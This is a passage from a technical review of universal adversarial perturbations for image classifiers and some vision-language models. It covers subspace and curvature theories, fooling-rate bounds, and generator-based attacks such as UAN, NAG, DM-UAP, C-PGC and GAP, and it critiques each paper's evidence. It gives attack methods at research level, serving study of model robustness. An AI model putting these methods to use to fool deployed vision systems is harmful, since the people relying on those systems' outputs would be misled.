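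Random vectors from the subspace fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new images. Random noise has to be five times as long to fool it on most of them. The 2016 iterative algorithm did about as well as the subspace vectors but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the leading singular vectors of the boundary normals did worse, which is the best evidence that curvature matters in addition to shared normals, though it comes from one small network. The leading directions of the subspaces for LeNet and NiN nearly coincided, which may be one reason universal perturbations transfer between networks.

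Results for CaffeNet on ImageNet give some support to the curvature explanation. The iterative algorithm doesn't use curvature information, yet its universal perturbation pointed in a direction where CaffeNet's decision boundary bends strongly towards the images, while the boundary was nearly flat in random directions. Shared positive curvature might also help explain why Choi and Farnia's directions lost so little effectiveness when they fixed the sign.

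Later measurements complicate this account. Paiton and colleagues, who also count bending towards the image as positive, found that the average curvature near images tends to be negative in ordinarily trained networks. This held in both the full pixel space and the subspaces of nearby boundary directions that they found for each image. The curved model could still be right, because the average over thousands of directions can be negative while the curvature along a few shared directions is positive, and every boundary point they examined had curvatures of both signs. But they searched for each image's subspace separately, so they did not test whether the images share one. Curvature at the nearest boundary point also describes the boundary only locally, whereas the theorem requires the boundary to stay inside the disk as far out as the perturbation reaches.

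### Viable subspaces

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) returns to shared gradients and drops the assumption that the boundary is flat. It considers a binary classifier that labels x positive if f(x) > 0, and an attacker who wants positive inputs to be labelled negative. The fooling rate of a subspace V at budget ε, written FR(V; ε), is the share of positive inputs for which some perturbation in V of L2 length at most ε makes f zero or negative.

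The perturbation may differ from input to input. The paper calls the case of a one-dimensional V a universal perturbation, but this definition still lets the attacker choose the size and sign separately for each input. That case is closer to what Choi and Farnia call a universal adversarial direction.

The central definition concerns how much of the gradient V contains. Let η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ be the unit vector along the gradient at x, and let Π_V η(x) be its projection onto V. The subspace is (α, δ)-viable if

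‖Π_V η(x)‖ ≥ α for at least a share 1 − δ of positive inputs.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a random subspace with k of the d dimensions keeps at least a fraction α = √(k/d) − t of the gradient's length for a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, where δ = 2exp(−t²d/2) and t is any positive number below √(k/d). On ImageNet, with k = 1,505 and t = 0.01, the subspace keeps at least 9% of the gradient's length for about 99.9% of inputs.

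For a learned subspace, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradient directions η(x) over positive inputs, and let s_k be the sum of its k largest eigenvalues. The subspace spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors is viable for any α below √s_k, with

δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

This argument extends the one behind SVD-Universal from one direction to k. The subspace is guaranteed to keep at least half of the gradient's length for 87% of inputs if s_k = 0.9, but for only a third of inputs if s_k = 0.5.

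The paper's proof equates the average squared projection with s_k, which is correct only if Σ is computed without subtracting the mean gradient direction, but the experiments subtract it. The guarantee still holds, because adding the mean back cannot reduce the average squared projection, but it can be much weaker. For a linear classifier, every η(x) is the same, so centring turns Σ into the zero matrix even though one direction fools the classifier on every input.

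### From viability to a fooling rate

A viable subspace is useful only if boundaries are close and gradients do not change too quickly. The bound therefore needs three more quantities:

- m_f(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ is the margin, a first-order estimate of the distance from a positive input to the boundary.
- β is a gradient strength that all but a share γ of positive inputs reach, so ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ β for the rest.
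- L limits how fast the gradient changes: between two positive inputs at distance s, it changes by at most Ls.

Start at x and move a distance s within V, against the projected gradient. The score initially falls at a rate of at least α‖∇f(x)‖. Because the gradient changes along the way, the score may recover by up to Ls²/2. As long as s is at most α‖∇f(x)‖/L, this recovery cancels at most half of the fall, and the score drops by at least sα‖∇f(x)‖/2. It therefore reaches zero if the margin is at most αs/2. For any budget ε up to αβ/L, this gives

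FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m_f(X) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ,

where P is the share of positive inputs, and the left side is an average over subspaces if V is random. The subtracted terms allow for inputs whose gradients lie mostly outside V or are too weak.

A small α raises the budget needed for a given margin and lowers the largest budget for which the bound holds. The bound covers margins up to α²β/(2L), so the largest margin it covers for a random subspace with α = 0.1 is a hundredth of the largest it covers for the full space. The bound is far more informative for a learned subspace that keeps most of the gradient.

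Dohmatob and colleagues tested their bounds on two-layer networks with simulated data and on a trained LeNet that distinguishes the digits 0 and 8, all with 784-dimensional inputs. They ran FGSM in random subspaces of various sizes, and separately used the top eigenvector of Σ, estimated from 1,000 inputs. Every measured fooling rate was at or above its bound. In each model, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate of its eigenvector rose quickly with the budget. The experiments confirm that the bounds hold in small two-class problems, but they don't show that the bounds are informative for an ImageNet classifier.

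### Where the assumptions fail

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L exists. For these networks, Dohmatob and colleagues instead assume that the gradient changes by at most θ within some radius of each input. They prove this only for wide networks whose hidden layers have random weights, and report that it also seems to hold for trained ones.

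The paper's bound for this case appears to contain a misprint. The paper replaces αε/2 with ε(1 − θ/(αβ)). When θ = 0, this expression no longer depends on how much of the gradient lies in V. Repeating the argument gives ε(α − θ/β), which agrees with the exact result for a linear classifier.

The restriction to two classes is less serious, since one class against all the others can be treated as a binary problem. The score is then that class's score minus the score of the runner-up, the highest-scoring other class, and its gradient jumps wherever the runner-up changes. All the bounds are for the L2 norm.

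Another theorem in the paper does not use gradients but makes a much stronger assumption about the data, that the positive inputs fill a bounded region uniformly. Under this assumption, a shift in some single direction moves nearly all of them out of the region. For example, almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so in 150,528 dimensions a shift of 2% of the radius in any direction moves more than 99.9% of the points outside. Real networks do not behave like this. In the 2016 experiments, random vectors of a similar relative size rarely fooled CaffeNet. Images of a class do not fill their region of pixel space uniformly, so the theorem is of little use for understanding classifiers of photographs.

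### Does vulnerability grow with the number of pixels?

The ball is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of most points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to the edge of any large region. This tendency is the basis of several theoretical arguments that adversarial perturbations are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this prediction by shrinking the same images to several sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The images showed vegetable seeds (VegSeed), showed food (Food-30), or were AI-generated, in which case the classifier had to identify which of ten generators made them (ResynthDB).

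They trained 192 networks, combining four architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training and two ways of cleaning the input. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which an attack fools the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this change for the most robust network at each size, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the corresponding L2 length.

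| Dataset | Error, 64 pixels | Error, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As the images get larger, the mean squared error falls by a factor of 6 to 23, so the perturbations become much fainter. Their total length still increases, because the number of pixel values grows 39-fold. Larger images are therefore clearly easier to attack by mean squared error, which is closer to what a viewer would notice, but not by total length. Mean squared error also falls for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, which on average needed about two to four times the error of untargeted attacks.

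The cause is less clear. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of pixel space each class occupies by fitting a box along its principal components. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, which violates the assumptions of most concentration theorems. These estimates are rough because they relied on flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies to reach 30,000 images per class. If they are right, high-dimensional geometry alone does not make adversarial perturbations unavoidable. However, tightly confined classes do not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

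The number of network inputs may not be the whole cause. One of the architectures resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to CLIP, a pretrained vision transformer, so the transformer always receives the same number of pixels. On Food-30, the error needed to fool the ordinarily trained version of this architecture still fell by a factor of 6.5 from the smallest images to the largest. The resizing step or the finer detail in the larger photographs may be responsible.

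Training also affects robustness. Adversarial training produced the most robust network for almost every dataset and size, although the error needed to fool those networks still fell as images grew. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than the architecture did. Neither study separates the effects of geometry, data and architecture. The resolution experiments always let the attacker change every pixel, so they don't show whether attacks confined to a few learned directions also become fainter as images grow.

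## Generators that turn random noise into universal perturbations

A linear subspace of perturbations contains some combinations that work poorly, but a generator can learn to exclude them. In 2017, two groups posted preprints three days apart on networks that turn random numbers into universal perturbations.

### Universal adversarial networks

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, call their generator a universal adversarial network, or UAN. A training step goes as follows:

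1. Draw a latent vector z of 100 normally distributed numbers and feed it to the generator, which outputs a pattern δ the size of an image.
2. Multiply δ by a factor that keeps its norm within the budget. Training starts at a tenth of the budget and raises the factor whenever the loss stops falling.
3. Add the scaled pattern δ′ to a training image, clip the result to the valid pixel range and give it to the target classifier, whose weights stay fixed.
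4. Adjust the generator's weights to lower the loss.

For an untargeted attack, let c be the label of the clean image and fᵢ the probability that the classifier gives class i. The loss is

max{ log f_c(x + δ′) − max over i ≠ c of log fᵢ(x + δ′), −κ } + α‖δ′‖.

The difference of logarithms is positive while the image keeps its label and negative once another class scores higher than c. Hayes and Danezis set κ to 0, so an image stops contributing to this term as soon as the perturbation fools the classifier. The last term favours small perturbations. For a targeted attack, the difference instead measures how far the strongest other class is ahead of the class the attacker wants.

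They trained the UAN on 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, tested it on the other 10,000, and ran the 2016 iterative algorithm for comparison. With an L-infinity budget of 10, the UAN raised VGG-19's error rate to 84.6%, against 82.3% for the iterative algorithm. The corresponding rates were 88.1% and 87.9% on ResNet-152, and 77.1% and 73.8% on Inception-V3. The UAN also produced higher error rates on all three CIFAR-10 networks under this norm. Under the L2 norm, the iterative algorithm did slightly better on four of the six networks, although the paper describes the UAN as consistently better. These error rates include images the network would have misclassified anyway, about 29% of all images for VGG-19, so they are not fooling rates.

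In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the UAN made the three networks output "golf ball", "broccoli" or "stone wall" for 45% to 73% of images, depending on the network and the class. The perturbations for "golf ball" contain a visible golf-ball texture.

Hayes and Danezis wanted the generator to learn many perturbations, but nothing in the loss rewards variety. A generator can achieve the lowest possible loss by outputting the same perturbation for every noise input z, provided it is the one with the lowest average loss over the training images. This problem resembles mode collapse in GANs, where a generator produces only a few kinds of output however its input varies.

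The evidence that the UAN avoided this is mixed. The structural similarity between two outputs, a score that is 1 for identical images, rose during training but never passed 0.8. The squared difference between the outputs kept growing, but it would also grow if both patterns became stronger. Hayes and Danezis then trained generators on a single fixed z and found error rates within one percentage point of those for varying z on three CIFAR-10 networks. They conclude that learning many perturbations does not reduce accuracy, but a generator that almost ignored z would give the same result.

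In an adversarial training experiment, they trained a UAN against a VGG-19 network for CIFAR-10, retrained the network on the UAN's perturbations, then trained a new UAN against the retrained network, and continued for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the network correctly labelled nearly all images with the perturbations it had trained on, but the next UAN still produced perturbations that fooled it. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first and last rounds, and eventually neither the attack nor the defence was gaining on the other.

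A new UAN may succeed against a retrained network because the previous UAN did not cover its target's whole perturbation set, or because retraining, which changes the decision boundaries, created new weaknesses. Testing each new perturbation on the previous version of the network would help to distinguish these explanations.

### A frozen classifier in place of the discriminator

NAG, the generator of Mopuri and colleagues, directly addresses the variety of the perturbations it produces. It replaces the discriminator with a frozen classifier, which can show whether a perturbation works. Unlike a discriminator, which is trained on real samples, the classifier provides no information about which perturbations the generator fails to produce. Training is also more stable because it is a single minimisation, with no second network trained against the generator.

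The loss has two parts. Let q′_c be the probability that the classifier still gives the original label c after the perturbation. The fooling loss is

L_f = −log(1 − q′_c).

The loss −log(1 − q′_c) is about 4.6 when q′_c is 0.99 and about 0.1 when q′_c is 0.1. Its derivative with respect to the classifier's raw score for class c is q′_c, so the images that the classifier still assigns to class c with the highest probability have the most influence on training. A more obvious choice would be to minimise log q′_c, which maximises the ordinary classification loss. The derivative would then be 1 − q′_c, and the images that the perturbation already fools would have the most influence. The difference may matter little in practice. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares loss functions and reports that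 single perturbations optimised with the ordinary classification loss fooled three networks on 94% of images on average.

For the diversity loss, NAG generates a batch of B perturbations and adds each one to a different image. It then shuffles the perturbations so that none stays with its first image, and adds them again. Every image xₙ now has two versions, one with δₙ and one with another perturbation δₙ′ from the batch. The loss is

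L_d = −Σ d(f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δₙ′)),

where f is the classifier's list of class probabilities and d is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Both versions contain the same image, so any difference in the output comes from the perturbations. The total loss is L_f + λL_d, with λ = 1 in the main experiments.

This term rewards perturbations that lead the classifier to different labels. It gives no reward for two patterns that look nothing alike if both make the classifier label every image a jigsaw puzzle. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the distance lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 when the two outputs have no class in common.

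The reward for further variety also shrinks quickly. Suppose a generator produced only K patterns, each equally likely and each leading to its own labels. Two random draws would be the same pattern with probability 1/K, so the average distance would be 1 − 1/K. Ten patterns would already give 90% of the maximum. The term therefore discourages complete collapse but does little to encourage variety beyond that.

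*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018), a follow-up, trains on synthetic images instead of photographs. Its diversity term compares every pair of perturbations in a batch, instead of one shuffled pairing, and is meant to prevent the generator from being able to produce only one strong perturbation.

NAG's generator starts from ten random numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fully connected layer expands them into a small grid, and a series of deconvolution layers enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels. The main text gives five deconvolution layers, but the appendix lists seven. Mopuri and colleagues trained a separate generator for each target network on 10,000 images, ten per class. When they used 50 or 100 random numbers instead of ten, the fooling rates hardly changed, but the perturbations looked less varied to them.

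### NAG's fooling rates

The table compares NAG with the 2016 iterative algorithm under an L-infinity budget of 10. For NAG, it reports the rate on the target network as a mean and standard deviation over 100 generated perturbations. The columns for other networks show each perturbation's average transfer rate to the remaining five networks in the table.

| Target network | NAG, own target | Iterative, own target | NAG, other networks | Iterative, other networks |
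|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% ± 1.8 | 93.7% | 60% | 50% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% ± 1.6 | 93.3% | 60% | 50% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% ± 1.6 | 78.9% | 62% | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% ± 2.8 | 78.3% | 64% | 62% |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% ± 2.5 | 77.8% | 71% | 61% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% ± 2.7 | 84.0% | 58% | 47% |

Mopuri and colleagues report a mean of 65.68% for NAG across results on the target network and transfer to other networks, against 57.66% for the iterative algorithm. NAG's mean includes results for ResNet-50, which the 2016 paper did not test. On the 36 combinations that both papers cover, NAG's mean is 66.9%. Its advantage is about 4 percentage points on the target network and 10 points on other networks, so most of the improvement is in transfer.

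Fooling rates on the target network vary little between samples, so nearly every sample works as a perturbation. The rates vary more when the perturbations are transferred to other networks. Over ten samples, perturbations made for VGG-F fooled VGG-16 on an average of 53% of images, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points.

Perturbations generated for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 80.6% of images, more than those generated for VGG-16 itself did. More effective perturbations for VGG-16 therefore existed within the same size limit, but its own generator did not typically produce them.

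Hayes and Danezis tried to reproduce NAG's results without its source code and did not succeed. The NAG paper now links to its code.

NAG needs a fair amount of training data. Its fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 62% after training on 1,000 images, 87% with 10,000 and 91% with 50,000. The average rate on three other networks rose from 39% to 63% and then 67%.

Mopuri and colleagues also trained one generator against all seven networks at once by adding up the losses. Its perturbations fooled the networks on 80% of images on average, compared with 88% for seven separate generators. They compare the 80% with 72.6%, the best average for a generator trained on one network, although that generator was tested on six networks it wasn't trained on. In a fairer test, they trained a generator on four networks and measured how often its perturbations fooled the other three. The rate was 76%, compared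 with 60% to 71% for generators trained on each of the four alone. The perturbation sets of different networks must therefore overlap enough for a generator to produce perturbations in the shared part.

### Walking through the latent space

Mopuri and colleagues examined the space between samples by generating perturbations at ten points on the line between two random latent vectors. For both ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the pattern changed smoothly and the fooling rate stayed high throughout. In one sequence, circular shapes gave way to curtain-like folds and then to waves.

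They take this as evidence that the generator has modelled the distribution faithfully. The smoothness is nearly automatic, because a neural network of this kind is a continuous function of its input. Every point between z₁ and z₂ also lies within the range of latent vectors used in training, so the generator had already learned to produce working perturbations there.

The result shows that a continuous path of effective perturbations can connect visibly different patterns. Comparing this path with the straight line between G(z₁) and G(z₂) in pixel space would show whether the generator's ability to follow a curved surface matters here. If the blends along that line fooled the network equally well, a linear description would be enough for this part of the set.

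### What the label counts measure

The main numerical evidence for variety is a count of predicted labels. Mopuri and colleagues averaged VGG-F's predictions over ten perturbations generated by NAG and found that 257 labels accounted for 95% of the predictions, compared with 173 for the iterative algorithm. The most common labels under NAG were jigsaw puzzle, maypole, otter, dome and electric fan.

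They also varied the weight λ of the diversity loss in generators for ResNet-50.

| Weight λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 adds 62 labels and lowers the fooling rate by 2.4 points. Raising it again to 10 adds only 33 more labels and lowers the fooling rate by more than 10 points. So λ controls a trade-off between fooling rate and label variety, and the default value looks like a sensible compromise.

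The label count is a poor measure of how much of the perturbation set the generator covers. It is close to what the diversity loss optimises, so a high count is partly a sign that training worked as designed. It also measures variety in the labels rather than in the perturbations. A generator that had collapsed to a single pattern would score well if that pattern scattered images over hundreds of labels, while one that produced a thousand quite different patterns would score badly if they all led to the same few labels.

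The number of labels needed to cover 95% of predictions also rises when perturbations fail to fool the classifier, because the measure, as the paper defines it, includes images whose label has not changed. The validation set contains equal numbers of images from 1,000 classes, so a perfect classifier would need 950 labels on unperturbed images. Some of the rise from 253 to 348 may therefore come from the additional 13% of images on which the perturbations no longer fool the classifier.

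The size of the generator's input also limits what it can produce. With ten latent numbers, its outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions, whereas the perturbation set has the full dimension of pixel space. The surface can fold to pass near many members of the set, but the folding is limited if the output changes smoothly with z. Ten numbers could be too few even for simple rearrangements. If six small patterns could each move independently across the image, describing their positions would take twelve numbers.

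A longer latent vector raises this limit but does not train the generator to use the extra dimensions. This may be why NAG's perturbations did not become more varied when the vector had 50 or 100 dimensions.

### Nearly perpendicular perturbations with the same content

Repeated runs of the 2016 iterative algorithm give nearly perpendicular perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as a sign of diversity, while Mopuri and colleagues judged the results similar. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that reconciles the two views.

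They computed targeted universal perturbations for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. The perturbations contained recognisable fragments of the target class, such as bird or cat heads, and the most recognisable patches accounted for most of the effect. Different starting points produced visually similar perturbations. When they added a penalty to make the network's internal responses to the perturbations perpendicular, the same fragments reappeared in different positions.

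Moving the fragments can make two vectors almost perpendicular without changing their content. Park, Wei and colleagues found that universal perturbations kept part of their effect after a shift across the image, whereas image-specific ones fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. They explain why one should expect this. Let T be a shift. A shifted photograph T(x) is about as natural as x, so a universal perturbation δ should also fool the network on T(x). If the network treats shifted images alike, then

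T(x) + δ and x + T⁻¹(δ)

should get the same label, because the second is the first shifted back. The shifted pattern T⁻¹(δ) is therefore a universal perturbation too.

Another of their experiments compares what the perturbations contain without relying on how they look. They gave images random labels, added to each image a perturbation targeted at its new label, and trained a fresh network on the result. The perturbations were the only link between images and labels. The new network correctly labelled 74.5% of ordinary test images when trained with image-specific perturbations and 23.2% when trained with universal ones, where guessing would give 10%. Using more distinct universal perturbations improved accuracy only marginally, though it should have helped more if separate runs had found substantially different features.

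The inner product is therefore a weak measure of diversity for patterns that can shift position. Mopuri and colleagues do not report inner products for NAG's samples. The samples they print look more varied than those of the iterative algorithm, but their numerical evidence of diversity concerns labels.

Park, Wei and colleagues found one effective way to increase variety. They trained a network to distinguish 60 narrower classes and targeted each one separately. The perturbations for different kinds of bird had distinct features, including the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich. But this network has different decision boundaries from the ten-class one, so its perturbations may not all belong to the original network's set.

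### Stronger perturbations from direct optimisation

Most work on universal perturbations still optimises a single vector. DM-UAP, the 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues, solves

max over δ of (1/n) Σ L(θᵢ*, xᵢ* + δ, yᵢ),

where L is the classification loss and yᵢ the label the network gives image xᵢ. The weights θᵢ* and the image xᵢ* are the pair with the lowest loss within a small distance of the originals. The perturbation must therefore fool slightly altered networks on images that these networks recognise especially well.

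Finding the best pair for every image would be too expensive, so DM-UAP works through batches of 125 images:

1. Copy the original network and take ten gradient steps on the copy's weights to lower its loss on the clean batch.
2. Take ten steps on the images themselves to lower the loss further.
3. Take one step on δ to raise the copy's loss on the adjusted images, then clip δ to the budget.

The next batch starts again from the original weights. The permitted changes to weights and images grow over 20 passes through the data, so δ is optimised on progressively harder cases. Optimising against many versions of the network makes δ less likely to depend on peculiarities of one set of weights.

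On the four networks that both papers attacked, DM-UAP's perturbations average a fooling rate of 95.6%, compared with 84.7% for NAG's samples. Zhang and colleagues report a slightly smaller gap over five networks, but their fifth column compares DM-UAP's result on AlexNet with NAG's on CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. DM-UAP also needs less data. With 500 images, it fooled ResNet-152 on 84% of validation images, more than NAG did with 4,000.

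Zhang and colleagues copied NAG's rates from the original paper, so the comparison is inexact. When they reran the 2016 iterative algorithm, it fooled GoogLeNet on 55% of images instead of the published 78.9%, so the software or the trained networks must have differed. On VGG-16 the rerun came within three points of the published rate, which makes the gap between DM-UAP and NAG more convincing on that network. DM-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 98.4% of images, more than seven standard deviations above the mean of NAG's samples. Unless the two copies of VGG-16 differ greatly, there are perturbations this strong that NAG's generator would practically never produce.

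DM-UAP took 2 hours and 21 minutes to compute one perturbation for VGG-16, and that perturbation contains no information about the rest of the set.

Weng and colleagues compared generators with directly optimised perturbations, using the same training images and losses, and concluded that the two methods' fooling rates did not differ significantly. But their generators take an image as input and output a different perturbation for each one, so the result doesn't show whether a generator fed with noise can match direct optimisation.

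Other recent work also looks for individual vectors. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) searches for one with an evolutionary algorithm. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) computes targeted universal perturbations on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and transfers them to ordinary classifiers. The perturbations succeeded on 84% to 90% of images from Caltech-101, a dataset of about 100 object classes. The released ones use L-infinity budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, well above the usual 10/255.

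*LAMP* attacks models that take several images in one prompt. Its success rate rose significantly when it used two universal perturbations instead of one, but did not rise significantly further when it used more. The lack of further improvement may reflect a limit on how many images an attacker needs to perturb rather than a shortage of different perturbations.

### Generators for vision-language models

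*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator to attack models that match images with text. Its method, C-PGC, feeds the generator noise and an encoding of the image's caption. Training pushes the perturbed image's representation away from its own captions and the original image, and towards captions of very different images. A second generator produces a single word, which replaces the word that contributes most to the text's encoding.

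With an image budget of 12/255, C-PGC's perturbations made the model ALBEF fail on 90% of the images for which it had originally retrieved the right caption. The failure rate was 70% for an adaptation of Generative Adversarial Perturbations, an earlier generator method, and 78% for ETU, which uses no generator. When transferred to a convolutional version of CLIP, C-PGC's perturbations succeeded on 54% of images, compared with 34% for ETU's.

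C-PGC draws its noise once and keeps it fixed throughout training, and the paper presents the result as a single image perturbation paired with a single word. The generator therefore serves to find one good vector rather than to model a set of universal perturbations.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the training objective matters more than a generator's ability to model distributions, which is their explanation for the strength of generators. ETU beat the older generator on five of the six models when each attack had full access to its target, and removing the contrastive objective from C-PGC lowered its success rate on ALBEF from 90% to 76%. A generator with a fixed input also has no distribution over noise to model.

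### A diffusion model over perturbations

A diffusion model generates a sample by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, trained one, called PDM, whose samples are perturbations. These are meant to protect photographs by stopping anyone from fine-tuning an image generator to reproduce the person shown. PDM takes a photograph as input and generates a perturbation for that photograph, so its perturbations are not universal. They also target image generators rather than classifiers.

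Unlike NAG, PDM learns from a collection of real samples. Park, Kang and Ahn ran an iterative attack on many images and trained PDM to imitate the results. They had to vary the attack's step size and number of steps, because a single setting gave almost the same perturbation every time for a given image and left "no distribution to learn". The variety in the training data therefore came partly from the settings they chose. A diffusion model trained this way learns the distribution of one attack's outputs, which may cover only a small part of the perturbation set.

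When trained only by imitation, PDM performed well below the iterative attack. A second training stage therefore rewards each sample for its protective effect, much as the fooling loss rewards NAG's generator. After this stage, PDM performed close to the iterative attack and took about one second per image, a tenth of the time. With perturbations about as visible as those of competing methods, PDM reduced a score for how well the fine-tuned model reproduces a face from 0.443 to 0.084, while the best competitor reduced it to 0.151. The reward has no term for variety, so the second stage could narrow the distribution learned in the first.

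Applying the same approach to universal perturbations would require a large collection of them. At DM-UAP's speed on VGG-16, computing 10,000 perturbations one after another would take about 2.7 years. The basic gradient method that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline took 28 minutes per perturbation, so computing 10,000 would still take more than six months.

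## Generators that compute a perturbation for each image

A generator that takes an image as input can fit the perturbation to that image, whereas a generator fed with noise, such as NAG, produces patterns that should work on any image. DeepFool and the gradient attacks solve a new optimisation problem for every image, but a generator g does almost all of its computation during training. After training, the attacker can compute a perturbation g(x) in one forward pass, without the classifier. This perturbation should belong to S(x), the set of perturbations that fool the classifier on x.

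A universal perturbation is the special case in which g gives the same output for every x. With a flexible enough network and perfect training, an image-dependent generator would therefore fool at least as many images as the best fixed pattern. But training may also produce a generator whose output is nearly the same for every image, which amounts to learning a member of U rather than how to compute a separate perturbation for each image.

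### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that turn an image x into a perturbed image g(x), which a classifier f should assign to a chosen class t. Each target class needs its own network. Training minimises

β · L₂(g(x), x) + L₂(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t)),

where L₂ measures the distance between two vectors and β sets how much a visible change costs. The function r takes the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, raises the target's to 1.5 times the highest one, and rescales them all to add up to 1. For probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the third class as target, it gives about (0.36, 0.10, 0.54). The original class should end up second, which discourages larger changes than the attack needs.

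On ImageNet, some networks rebuilt the whole image, while others computed only a change to add to it. The rebuilding networks made Inception ResNet v2 output the target class for 57% to 92% of images. The others succeeded on 43% to 86% of images when the target was binoculars, soccer ball or zebra, but on at most 0.2% when it was volcano. The loss penalises large perturbations but sets no limit on their size, so these rates are not comparable with rates measured under a fixed limit.

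The networks that computed only a perturbation produced outputs that depended little on the input image. One of them added the same faint piece of a soccer ball, in the same place, to every photograph. This network ends in a fully connected layer that turns 512 numbers into 268,203 pixel values. If that layer is linear, its output for any image is one fixed pattern plus a linear combination of at most 512 others, so the network's perturbations lie in an offset linear subspace.

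The rebuilding networks changed each image differently, but they also blurred edges they couldn't reproduce. This blurring depends on the image whether or not it helps to fool the classifier. Baluja and Fischer call the outputs exceptionally diverse, but each network gives only one output per image, and their examples come from several networks with different architectures and target classes.

Transfer to other classifiers was weak. On MNIST, one set of networks succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier used in training and on 8% to 29% against four others. The rate was 16% against one of these four, which had the same architecture as the training classifier but different initial weights. When Baluja and Fischer trained against three classifiers at once, the rates on two unseen ones rose to 35% and 64%. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also describes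 the transfer as fairly poor without this joint training.

### Generative Adversarial Perturbations

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the size penalty with a hard budget. Their method, GAP, uses image-to-image networks, which shrink the input to a coarse grid, process it and enlarge it again. It multiplies the output g(x) by

min(1, ε / ‖g(x)‖),

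adds the result to the image, and clips the sum to the valid pixel range. For an untargeted attack, the loss is

−log H, with H = −log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class c after the perturbation.

As in NAG's fooling loss, the outer logarithm gives the most influence to images that the classifier still gets right. If training applies the logarithm to each image separately, it lowers the raw score of class c with weight (1 − p_c)/H. This weight is about 0.99 when p_c is 99% and 0.21 once p_c has fallen to 1%.

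GAP's generator takes the photograph as input in its image-dependent mode and a random pattern in its universal mode. Because that pattern stays fixed throughout training, the universal mode is just an indirect way to optimise a single vector. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that changing the pattern would yield a diverse set of universal perturbations, but there is no reason to expect a generator trained on one pattern to work well with another.

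Under an L2 budget of 2,000, the universal mode fooled VGG-16 on 93.9% of images and VGG-19 on 94.9%, higher rates than the 2016 iterative algorithm achieved. It fooled ResNet-152 on 79.5% of images, compared with 88.5% for the iterative algorithm. The next table compares the two modes under an L-infinity budget of 10. The last row gives the average success rate over ten randomly chosen target classes.

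| Classifier and attack | Universal mode | Image-dependent mode |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untargeted | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19, untargeted | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Inception-v3, targeted | 52.0% | 89.1% |

On VGG-16, the image-dependent generator did worse than a fixed pattern, but better training would have prevented this. The benefit of using the image is clearest in the targeted attack.

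Poursaeed and colleagues report that their generator takes 0.28 milliseconds to produce a perturbation for Inception-v3. The same type of generator took 336 milliseconds on street scenes with about six times as many pixels, so the first figure probably excludes much of the computation. Even the slower time is short compared with attacks that run for minutes on each image.

### Training on comics and paintings

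Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted a generator that works on classifiers and images it has never encountered. Later papers call their method CDA. Its loss compares the classifier's raw scores a′ for the perturbed image with its scores a for the clean one. If y is the label of the clean image, the generator maximises

−log [ exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k) ].

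This relativistic loss rewards changes in the class scores, regardless of their initial values. Raising a class's score from −5 to 3 counts as a gain of 8, even if the original class still has the highest score, 10. Ordinary cross-entropy mostly rewards raising the class with the second-highest score, since that class already has the most probability after the top one.

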